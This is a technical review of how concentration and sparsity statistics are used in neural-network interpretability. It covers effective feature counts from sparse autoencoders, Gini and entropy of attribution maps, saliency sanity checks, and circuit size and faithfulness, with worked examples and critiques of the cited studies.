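The best evidence for F comes from 100 toy models that each compress 20 features into five neurons. Bereska and colleagues first computed F/N from the toy models' own weights, then trained autoencoders with 40 latents and computed it again from the autoencoders' activations. The two versions correlated at 0.94, so F ranks these models well even when it is computed through an autoencoder. But the correlation doesn't show that the values are right, because an estimate that was always double the true value would correlate perfectly.

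They also tested whether F keeps growing as the dictionary gets wider. They used a network with 64 hidden neurons that computes whether certain groups of bits contain an odd number of 1s, and varied the dictionary from half to 16 times the width of the hidden layer. F levelled off when the L1 penalty's weight λ was 0.1 or 1, but kept growing when it was 0.01, probably because the autoencoder was splitting single features among several latents. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether. It is unclear whether F would stay level in much wider dictionaries. In Dorrell's analysis of ideal solutions, a wide enough dictionary splits the data until every direction in the data has its own latent.

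Results were more encouraging for two simple algorithms, reversing and sorting a sequence. As Bereska and colleagues compressed the models into fewer dimensions, F/N rose to about 1 and then stopped rising. Further compression lowered F and eventually ruined performance. This is expected if the tasks use nearly all their features on every input, which would prevent superposition.

F also fell sharply during grokking, when a network that has memorised its training data suddenly begins to generalise. In a network trained on addition modulo 53, the drop coincided with the improvement on new examples. A plausible explanation is that the network replaced many memorised answers with a compact rule, but the experiment used only one small network and one random seed.

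Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered F by up to 50%. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network copies each feature across several neurons, so that losing one neuron doesn't erase the feature, and that this leaves room for fewer features. F fell more in narrow networks, which fits this explanation. But accuracy also fell, so the networks may have learned less.

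Their main application was adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. If superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs, this training should reduce it. The results went both ways:

- On image tasks with two classes, F rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%.
- Networks with 8 hidden units lost effective features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes.
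- In ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, F fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late ones.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add defensive features, while those without it drop some. The trends were statistically significant, but in some networks F rose under mild adversarial training and then fell below its starting value under stronger training.

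### What else can change F

The autoencoder's penalty can change F even if the autoencoder finds the right features. Suppose four latents are active equally often, three with strength 1 and one with strength 3. F is then 3.46. An L1 penalty that subtracts 0.5 from every strength lowers F to 2.93, because the weak latents lose a larger fraction of their activation. If the network's activations double and the penalty stays the same, F rises to 3.26. The adversarial experiments used the same λ throughout, so a change in the size of the activations could account for part of the change in F.

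F equals the number of features only if each latent matches one feature and all the latents have equal shares. F falls when the autoencoder misses or merges features, as in hedging, and usually rises when it splits one feature among several latents. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend using F only to compare networks under identical settings. But autoencoders trained with identical settings can still differ in quality. Simon and colleagues showed that the same configuration can leave almost no dead latents on one model and most of the dictionary dead on another.

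The absolute values are uncertain as well. For one feed-forward layer of Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues report 5,600 effective features in one place and 10,000 in another. The layer has 512 neurons, so this is about 11 or 20 effective features per neuron. Both figures are far below a simple count of the latents that were active at least once in that layer, which is about 21,000.

To compare F between two networks, one should centre and rescale both sets of activations, match the autoencoders on reconstruction error, and repeat the comparison at several widths and values of λ. It also helps to compute F with and without the dense latents, and with each antipodal pair counted as one. If any of these choices changes which network has the larger F, the difference may come from the autoencoders.

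## Gini and entropy of input attributions

Researchers also use concentration statistics to judge explanations of single decisions. An attribution method divides a network's output among the pixels, words or table columns of its input, and many researchers consider the explanation better when the attribution is concentrated on a few of them. Such an explanation is easier to read, but a high Gini coefficient can also come from a mostly blank input or a wrong explanation.

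### How integrated gradients work

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as one input changes. It can miss inputs that matter. Suppose a model outputs x or 1, whichever is smaller. At x = 4 the gradient is 0 because a small change in x doesn't change the output, but setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

The method of integrated gradients solves this by looking at the whole path from a neutral input to the real one:

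1. Choose a baseline u that stands for missing information, such as a black image.
2. Move in a straight line from u to the input x, and average the gradient for each entry along the way.
3. Multiply each entry's average gradient by the distance it moved, xᵢ − uᵢ.

For a model F, the attribution of entry i is therefore

(xᵢ − uᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(u + α(x − u)) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is ¼, and multiplying by 4 gives an attribution of 1, the whole change in the output. Attributions from this method always add up to F(x) − F(u). For a linear model with weights (3, 1, 0), an input of (1, 2, 5) and a baseline of zeros, the attributions are 3, 2 and 0.

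### Sparseness and complexity

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the Gini coefficient of an attribution's absolute values to measure how concise it is. Its motivating example is a loan decision, which customers and regulators want explained in simple terms. In the same year, Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed using the Shannon entropy of the inputs' shares of the total absolute attribution. The attributions 3, 2 and 0 have a Gini coefficient of 0.40 and an entropy of 0.67 nats.

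The two measures are now called "sparseness" (Gini, where higher is better) and "complexity" (entropy, where lower is better). Both are available in Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) places them in the same category of quality measure. Other categories include faithfulness (whether changing the highlighted inputs changes the prediction), robustness (whether similar inputs get similar explanations) and localisation (whether the highlighted pixels lie on the object).

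### Adversarial training and L1 penalties

Chalasani and colleagues asked whether adversarial training makes attributions more concentrated. They changed each entry of a training example by at most ε. For a linear classifier with weights w, the most harmful change lowers the correct class's score by ε‖w‖₁, so the L1 norm of the weights becomes part of the loss.

They proved, under some assumptions about the data, that this removes weak features. Let a be a feature's average association with the correct label. If the feature has a small weight of the right sign, a training step changes that weight roughly in proportion to a − ε. With ε = 0.1, the weight grows for a feature with an association of 0.3 and shrinks for one with 0.05. In a linear model, an input with zero weight gets zero attribution, so the attributions become sparser too.

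Chalasani and colleagues compared adversarial training with an L1 penalty on the weights, using convolutional networks on three image data sets and logistic regression on two tabular data sets. The table shows changes relative to ordinary training, with attributions computed by integrated gradients.

| Data set | Gini gain, adversarial | Gini gain, L1 | Accuracy lost, adversarial | Accuracy lost, L1 |
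|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57% | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (table) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Spambase (table) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Adversarial training had a much larger effect on images. On tabular data the two methods were nearly tied, as expected if adversarial training of a linear model acts much like an L1 penalty. This theory doesn't cover deep networks, so the larger gap on images remains unexplained. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a Gini gain of 0.06 lowers the effective number of pixels, n(1 − G), by about 47.

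Because the attribution method stayed the same and the network changed, the gain may reflect a real change in what the network uses. Comparing two attribution methods on one network is riskier. What the network uses is then fixed, so if the two methods conflict, at least one must be wrong, unless they measure different things. Even so, the experiments measured only concentration and accuracy, and did not test whether the highlighted pixels were the ones that affected predictions.

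### Training for a high Gini coefficient

In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) added a penalty based on the Gini coefficient to the training objective. The penalty is lower when the network's attributions are concentrated on a few features. They preferred it to an L1 penalty on weights, which can favour a model that spreads small weights over many features.

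The test used medical records of 13,000 patients, with 118 input columns, to predict who would be alive ten years later. Erion and colleagues trained on only 100 patients at a time and repeated this 200 times with new samples. Networks trained with the Gini penalty were sparser and significantly more accurate than those trained with L1 or several other penalties. Applying the Gini penalty to plain gradients also made networks sparser, but not more accurate than the best alternatives.

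The gain in accuracy is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the Gini coefficient. With more features than training patients, a network can easily fit chance patterns, and relying on fewer features limits this. The high Gini coefficient is weaker evidence because training optimized for it directly.

The penalty also applies to attributions averaged over the data set, which can differ greatly from single explanations. Suppose one patient's prediction depends only on age and another's only on blood pressure. Each explanation is as concentrated as possible, but the averages for the two features are equal and have a Gini of 0. The penalty would push the network towards using the same feature for both patients. It is more useful for reducing the number of laboratory tests a clinic orders than for giving each patient a short explanation.

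### Blank inputs, baselines and resolution

Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient for each input entry xᵢ by xᵢ − uᵢ, where uᵢ is the baseline, so an entry equal to its baseline gets an attribution of zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel in an MNIST image gets zero whatever the network computes. If four-fifths of an image is black, the Gini coefficient is at least 0.80. It would be about 0.88 even if the remaining pixels were equally bright and had random, normally distributed gradients.

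Tabular data can have the same problem. The Mushroom data set has 22 categorical properties, encoded as 120 columns of zeros and ones, with one 1 per property. With a baseline of zeros, at least 98 columns get no attribution, so the Gini can't fall below 0.82. Chalasani and colleagues noticed this and therefore reported gains over an ordinary model instead of raw values. That makes comparisons within a data set fairer, but a gain of 0.06 is still harder to achieve when the Gini starts near 1.

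Changing the baseline can greatly change the Gini of the attributions, even when the model and image stay the same. For example, if a model adds up four pixels and the image is (1, 0, 0, 0), a black baseline gives attributions of (1, 0, 0, 0), which have a Gini of 0.75. A grey baseline of 0.5 gives (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and the Gini of their absolute values is 0. Erion and colleagues avoid choosing a single baseline by averaging over baselines drawn from the data. Their method can assign nonzero attributions to black pixels, so its Gini isn't comparable with that of integrated gradients from a black baseline.

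Image size also affects both statistics. A black border adds only zeros, so it raises the Gini but not the entropy. Doubling the resolution, so that each pixel becomes four equal ones, leaves the Gini unchanged but raises the entropy by ln 4, or 1.39.

Smoothing an attribution map worsens both scores. If a map of 100 pixels has all its attribution on one pixel, its Gini is 0.99 and its entropy is 0. Spreading the attribution evenly over nine pixels changes these to 0.91 and 2.20. Methods such as GradCAM compute a coarse map from a late layer and then enlarge it, so they are at a disadvantage on both scores, even though their maps may be more accurate than sharper ones.

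### Concentrated but wrong

The Gini index and entropy are computed from the attribution values alone, without using the network or the positions of the pixels. Moving all the attribution values from a dog to the sky behind it changes neither score. A method that always assigned all attribution to the top-left pixel would get the best possible score on both.

A correct attribution can score badly on Gini and entropy. Suppose a model measures the average brightness of an image. For an all-white image and a black baseline, every pixel contributes equally, so the correct attribution has a Gini of 0 and the highest possible entropy. A more concentrated attribution would be easier to read but would misrepresent the model. Concentration is a reasonable way to choose between two attributions only if they are about equally faithful.

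### MetaQuantus

Quality measures are hard to test because the correct explanation is usually unknown. Hedström and colleagues therefore tested whether a measure responds sensibly when the input or the network changes. Their framework, MetaQuantus, works as follows:

1. Add noise to the input, or multiply the network's weights by random factors with a mean of 1. A minor disturbance leaves the predicted class unchanged, and a disruptive one changes it.
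2. After a minor disturbance, check that the measure's scores have a similar distribution and that it ranks attribution methods in the same order.
3. After a disruptive disturbance, check that the scores change and that they get worse.
4. Average the four results, each of which runs from 0 to 1.

They applied this to ten measures in five categories. The complexity category, which contains the Gini and entropy measures, had the lowest average. Each of the last two columns below gives two results, the first for disturbing the input and the second for disturbing the weights.

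| Data set | Measure | Overall score | Same ranking after minor disturbance | Worse score after disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Gini | 0.64 | 0.87, 0.86 | 0.65, 0.40 |
| ImageNet | Entropy | 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.23, 0.12 |
| MNIST | Gini | 0.56 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.57, 0.08 |
| MNIST | Entropy | 0.52 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.16, 0.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gini | 0.54 | 0.83, 0.83 | 0.49, 0.08 |
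| Fashion-MNIST | Entropy | 0.52 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.09, 0.00 |
| Digits on photographs | Gini | 0.62 | 0.81, 0.83 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Digits on photographs | Entropy | 0.54 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.21, 0.08 |

Gini and entropy both rank attribution methods consistently, and entropy does so almost perfectly. The two faithfulness measures in the study scored only 0.18 to 0.72 for consistency. A researcher who ranks methods by entropy will therefore probably get the same ranking on slightly different inputs.

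Entropy's overall scores of 0.52 to 0.56 and Gini's of 0.54 to 0.64 are less impressive than they look, because a useless measure scores 0.5. Hedström and colleagues made up such a measure to check the framework. It returns the same scores whatever happens, so it passes both stability checks and fails both checks for a response.

The main weakness is that the Gini score can stay nearly the same when a disturbance changes the network's prediction. In one of the two MNIST tests, the scores before and after a disturbance were statistically about as similar for these disruptive disturbances (average p-value of 0.95) as for minor ones (0.93).

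The entropy results in the last column are puzzling. In the first ImageNet test, Gini got worse in 65% of cases but entropy in only 23%, although a less concentrated map usually has both a lower Gini and a higher entropy. This may be because the comparison treated higher entropy as better. If so, correcting it would raise entropy's score in that test from 0.59 to about 0.73, assuming few ties. This explanation fits the second set of results less well, because both measures have low values there. Entropy's low position in the comparison is therefore uncertain.

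Another problem is that the criterion assumes disrupting a network should make its explanations less concentrated, but a damaged network may rely on very few inputs. Heap and colleagues found something similar inside language models, where latents from random networks were active on fewer distinct tokens than latents from trained ones. Hedström and colleagues warn that their tests measure reliability, and that a reliable measure may still fail to measure explanation quality.

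### Randomising the network

Another approach is to test the attribution method. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an explanation of what a network learned should change if the learning is removed. One of their tests replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The other trains a second network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its saliency maps with those of the original.

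Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the weight randomization test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. A map of edges can be highly concentrated, so a Gini coefficient would not reveal the failure.

After randomisation, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird. Its rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero when signs were included. Gini and entropy both use absolute values, so they discard the signs, which are the part of the map that changed most.

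Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the outline survived because the method multiplies by the input. They multiplied one image by each of two unrelated random vectors instead of gradients, and the image's structure dominated both results, especially when much of the image was blank. A concentrated map from integrated gradients may therefore reflect the image more than the network.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the maps for a trained network and a random one could both correctly highlight it. Their similarity would then not mean that the attribution method is flawed.

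They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, the maps from guided backpropagation changed with training and highlighted the espresso rather than the baboon.

This is a good argument against rejecting guided backpropagation altogether, although it rests on looking at example maps. On ordinary images, though, the method's maps still look much the same for trained and random networks. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that passing a randomisation test may be too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad ones. Their paired photographs are a better check on a concentrated explanation, because the relevant half is known. A map that highlighted only the baboon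 would be clearly wrong, but it could have the same Gini as one that highlighted only the espresso.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) introduces a later variant of the test that compares the entropies of the two maps instead of the maps themselves. A method scores well if the entropy of its map rises sharply when the weights are randomised. This avoids the choice of a similarity measure, but it can miss large changes. If randomisation moves a compact bright patch from one object to another, the entropy stays the same and the method's score doesn't reflect the change. Methods that multiply by the input are also at a disadvantage on mostly blank images, because the blank pixels limit how far the entropy can rise.

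### Concentration and faithfulness

If concentrated explanations were usually more accurate, Gini and faithfulness scores should rise together. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) compared the two scores in *Finding the right XAI method*, using climate science networks that identify the decade of a global temperature map. They scored each attribution method against a random explanation.

Integrated gradients and other methods that multiply by the input did well on concentration and faithfulness but less well on randomisation tests. Plain gradients and their smoothed versions showed the opposite pattern. These results seem to support using concentration as a sign of faithfulness.

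However, multiplying by the input could cause all three results. The maps show deviations from average temperature, so attributions are close to zero wherever the temperature was near average, which concentrates them elsewhere. Replacing those near-average points with the average in a faithfulness test hardly changes the prediction, which matches their low attributions. The temperature pattern also remains in the attributions when the weights are randomized. Concentration and faithfulness may therefore agree because of one shared design choice.

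Rescaling against a random explanation also affects the two concentration measures differently. Bommer and colleagues rescale each measure so that a random explanation scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. If a map spreads its attribution evenly over a tenth of the 13,680 grid points, and the random explanation has values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the map scores 0.85 on Gini but only 0.23 on entropy. The two measures can rank methods in the same order, but the sizes of their scores aren't comparable.

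In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) changed the network instead of the attribution method. They removed the smallest 10% to 70% of the weights from an image classifier, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained it. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%. To measure faithfulness, they removed the highest-rated pixels first and recorded how quickly accuracy fell.

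For plain gradients, concentration and faithfulness rose roughly together. The Gini peaked with about 10% of the weights removed, and faithfulness peaked at 20%. For integrated gradients, the Gini peaked at about 20%, where faithfulness had barely changed. Faithfulness improved only beyond 30% and was highest at 50–70%, so someone who pruned until the Gini peaked would have stopped before the explanations became more faithful.

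Suwal and colleagues also extracted recurring visual patterns from the network's activations. For the parachute class, these patterns were clearest with little or no pruning and became mixed with unrelated textures from 30% onwards. So the amount of pruning that gave the most faithful maps also gave less coherent patterns. The study covers one network design and ten image classes, and its finding about patterns comes from inspecting a single class. But it still shows that a higher Gini doesn't reliably indicate either of the other two properties.

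### Do shorter explanations help people?

The case for concentrated attributions depends on whether they help readers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested a related question in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two or eight features. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result.

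Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped them. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The experiment suggests that short explanations help people predict what a model will do, but it gives no evidence that they help people correct its mistakes. It is only indirect evidence about attributions, because the participants saw the complete workings of a simple model, whereas an attribution map is a partial and possibly wrong account of a complicated one. A more direct experiment would show people equally faithful attributions of different lengths, include cases where the network is wrong, and count how often people notice the error.

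## Concentration of effects among internal components

A list of the inputs that mattered doesn't show how the network used them. To find out, researchers look for the internal parts, such as attention heads, neurons or latents, that produce a behaviour. They call a small group of these parts and the connections between them a circuit. A concentration statistic can measure how much of the effect comes from a few parts, but a high concentration doesn't guarantee that those parts can produce the behaviour by themselves.

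### Measuring a component's effect

Ablation directly measures a neuron's effect on a model's output. For example, a language model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the logit difference between the two words measures the strength of that preference. Researchers replace one neuron's activation with its average, or with its value on a counterfactual prompt such as "The parent", and record how much the logit difference falls.

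This takes a separate run for every component, which is slow in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Gradients give an approximation for all of them at once. If m is the logit difference and v is a neuron's activation, then

effect of v ≈ (v on the original prompt − v on the counterfactual) × ∂m/∂v

If a neuron's activation is 3 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and its gradient is 0.2, its estimated effect is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. If the gradient changes between the two activations, researchers can use integrated gradients, but these take several backward passes. Arora and colleagues use RelP, which needs only one backward pass because it holds the attention patterns, the normalization scales and part of each neuron's nonlinearity fixed at their values for the prompt.

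### Circuit size and retained behaviour

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define a circuit's faithfulness as

[m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

where m(nothing) is the score with every component ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. The circuit's size is the number of components needed to reach a stated faithfulness.

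The components with the largest individual effects may not form a working circuit. Suppose a model has 1,000 components and a logit difference of 10, which falls to 0 when all of them are ablated:

- Ten strong components add 0.6 each, but only if they receive a signal from an earlier component, P.
- Another component, Q, sends the same signal, so ablating P or Q alone changes nothing.
- The other 988 components add 4 in total, or about 0.004 each.

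The individual effects add up to 10, and the top ten components account for 60% of the total. But a circuit of only those ten does nothing because it contains neither P nor Q.

| Components kept | Number | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Top ten and P | 11 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Top ten, P and 741 weak ones | 752 | 9 | 0.9 |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |

P is essential to this circuit, but its measured effect is zero because Q backs it up. Without Q, ablating P would lower the score by 6, and P would rank first. The circuit's size also depends heavily on the faithfulness cut-off, growing from 11 components at 60% to 752 at 90%.

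Real language models also have backup components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer can cause another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for many individual heads in later layers, although the compensation was usually incomplete.

The signs of the effects also matter. If the 988 weak components each lowered the score, the total absolute effect would still be 10, but the full model would score only 2 and the circuit of eleven would have a faithfulness of 3. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores based on a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The area under the curve rewards circuits that do better than the model, while the area between the curve and 1 penalises any difference from the model.

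Using the whole curve avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it makes the scores insensitive to differences between small circuits. The horizontal axis is the fraction of the model's connections, so circuits with less than 10% of the connections take up only a tenth of the axis. A method that reaches full faithfulness with 0.1% of the connections scores only slightly better than one that needs 2%.

A circuit's size also depends on the units used to build it. Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits of feed-forward neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the coordinates of the same layers' outputs. They suggest this is because each neuron has its own nonlinearity, while the output coordinates have no special role. With RelP, another attribution method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect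 faithfulness. Ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of the behaviour, so few backups can have remained outside the circuit.

### Connections between latents

Activation sparsity reveals little about how a layer computes its output. Suppose one autoencoder describes a layer's input and another its output, both with an L0 of 32. Every active output latent could still depend on every active input latent, giving 32 × 32 = 1,024 connections for a single token.

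Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, measure these connections with the Jacobian, a table of slopes. The entry for output latent i and input latent j is

Jᵢⱼ = ∂(output latent i) / ∂(input latent j)

One autoencoder decodes the input latents, the feed-forward layer processes the result, and a second autoencoder encodes the output. The two autoencoders are trained together, with an L1 penalty on the entries of this mapping's Jacobian. In Pythia-410M, a moderate penalty made the Jacobian much sparser, with slightly worse reconstruction and similar automated interpretability scores.

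The Jacobian entries for active latents are almost never exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues count how many exceed a threshold such as 0.01. This count depends on the scale of the entries, so they also compared several norms of the Jacobian. The norms that depend mostly on the largest entries changed much less than L1 and L2. If the penalty had only scaled the entries down, all the norms would have fallen by the same proportion, so most of the effect was a real increase in sparsity.

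The Jacobian's sparsity also distinguished trained transformers from random ones, which automated interpretability scores had failed to do in experiments by Heap and colleagues. The Jacobian was sparser in trained transformers even with ordinary autoencoders, though the gap was fairly small, and adding the penalty widened it. This difference is better evidence of learned computation than sparse activations are, because a random layer can pass on the sparsity of its input. The norm check matters here too, since randomising the weights can change the size of the Jacobian's entries.

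A layer can have a sparse Jacobian without doing anything interesting. If a layer only copied each feature, every output latent would depend on just one input latent, and the Jacobian would be as sparse as possible. One of the strongest connections that Farnik and colleagues found joins two latents that are both active just before the "'t" in words like "didn't" and "couldn't", so it may be little more than copying.

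A slope also describes only small changes. To test larger ones, Farnik and colleagues lowered input latents by 1 (a typical activation was 2.5). The Jacobian predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. In most of the rest, the slope was near zero but the output latent changed a lot, usually because lowering the input pushed it below its activation threshold.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

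Researchers can also make the connections sparse while training the network itself. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They measured circuit size as follows:

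1. Choose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.
2. For each task, learn which nodes to keep by minimising the task loss and the number of nodes together. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual-stream coordinate.
3. Fix every other node at its average over the training text.
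4. Find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the correct token.
5. Count the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes, and take the geometric mean over the tasks.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Ablating the circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

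Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

Gao and colleagues tested whether each node in a circuit could work as a switch with only two values. This tended to work better in models with more nonzero weights, although the results were noisy. A circuit with fewer connections may therefore rely more on exact activation strengths, which also need explaining.

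Residual-stream kurtosis also rose as the weights became sparser. This is unsurprising because rotating the stream would make the zero weights nonzero, so the stream's coordinates are special by design.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights, so its evidence doesn't depend on finding circuits. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers could be explained individually, far more than in dense ones.

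### Interference weights

In a dense model, one can calculate a direct connection between any two units, called a virtual weight, by multiplying the first unit's output direction by the second's input direction. But a large virtual weight may do nothing useful, because superposition makes these directions overlap, which creates connections even between unrelated units. Researchers call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

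Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic studied interference weights in a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). They replaced the model's feed-forward layer with a transcoder and calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and output logits. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

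The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight has little effect because other parts of the model make "utions" very unlikely. Turner and colleagues measure this with a statistic they call effectiveness, which estimates how much removing a weight would change the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ × average over tokens of Var(a)

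Here a is the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance weights each output token by its probability. If a virtual weight adds c to the logit of only one token, with probability p, the variance is c²p(1 − p), and the effectiveness is half that. Adding 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million gives an effectiveness of 0.0000045. Adding 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3 gives 0.026, nearly 6,000 times as much.

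A few of the weights from "IN" to the output tokens account for most of the effects, so the concentration of the raw weights is misleading. The raw weights are roughly normally distributed, and their absolute values have a Gini coefficient of only about 0.41. Their effectiveness, however, varies by ten orders of magnitude, with a median 10,000 times smaller than the maximum.

Large weights can also cancel each other out. One latent was active mainly on line breaks, but its largest positive weights came from positions in the text. Attention supplied nearly opposite position signals, so their sum was roughly constant. Someone who looked only at the largest weights would have wrongly concluded that the latent tracked position.

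Effectiveness was a much better guide than size to which weights the model needed. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss more at every level of pruning. Size is sometimes a reasonable guide, though. For a latent active on Chinese text, the largest weights promoted parts of Chinese characters, as expected.

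Turner and colleagues also measured helpfulness, the average rise in loss when a weight is ablated, because effectiveness doesn't show whether a weight improves the predictions. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but many weights of moderate effectiveness were harmful. Helpfulness is the more direct measure, but calculating it for every weight would take too much compute, even in this tiny model.

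Turner and colleagues estimated from a random sample that 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That small share is still about 8 million weights, more than the original model had. Reaching 99% takes 13.6% of the virtual weights, or about 45 million. The researchers suspect that a different set of units would give a sparser description, so these large counts may reflect their choice of units more than the network.

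### When a small circuit is a finding about the network

How well a circuit appears to work depends on the prompts and on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested a well-known GPT-2 circuit for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". The original study reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. In the retest, the score could rise above 100% or fall below 0% depending on whether Miller and colleagues ablated nodes or connections, which replacement values they used, and whether they ablated every token position.

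How researchers remove a component affects what a circuit test measures. Setting a component to zero removes everything it carries, while replacing its value with the one from a similar prompt removes only what differs between the two prompts. If the task is to predict a name, a circuit tested with zeros must include the parts that make the model produce a name. A circuit tested with values from similar prompts needs only the parts that determine which name it produces. The sizes of the two circuits therefore aren't comparable, even if both circuits are correct.

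Average faithfulness can also be high despite large errors on individual prompts. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit has 0 on one and 8 on the other, the circuit's average faithfulness is 100% even though it is off by 4 on both. One measure in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) averages the absolute difference between circuit and model on each prompt, which gives an error of 4 in this example.

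The search for a small circuit can create a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the OpenAI work on models trained on simple stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the same pruning method also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for the nonsense task of following male names with "is" and female names with "when". The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

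In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right answer a probability of 0.81 on those prompts, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut.

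Drori mostly set ablated nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Setting nodes to zero usually gave smaller circuits, so Gao and colleagues' circuits may be more faithful than Drori's. Drori's results cast doubt on the pruning method but don't show that sparse training fails. They also weaken the 16-fold comparison, because using the same pruning method on both models is fair only if it is equally likely to find false circuits in each.

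Replacing parts of a model before looking for a circuit can also produce a circuit that misrepresents how the model works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders whose latents can write to several later layers. In a toy model with a known mechanism, they could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts that matched the model's behaviour.

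Comparing a circuit with random ones is a useful minimum check. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) found a circuit for the indirect object identification task that uses 0.4% of GPT-2's nodes. At least 80% of the time, it was more faithful than random circuits with up to about 60% of the nodes. But random circuits are a weak baseline for a circuit that an algorithm has optimised. A stricter comparison would use circuits found by running the same search on a nonsense task or on a network with random weights.

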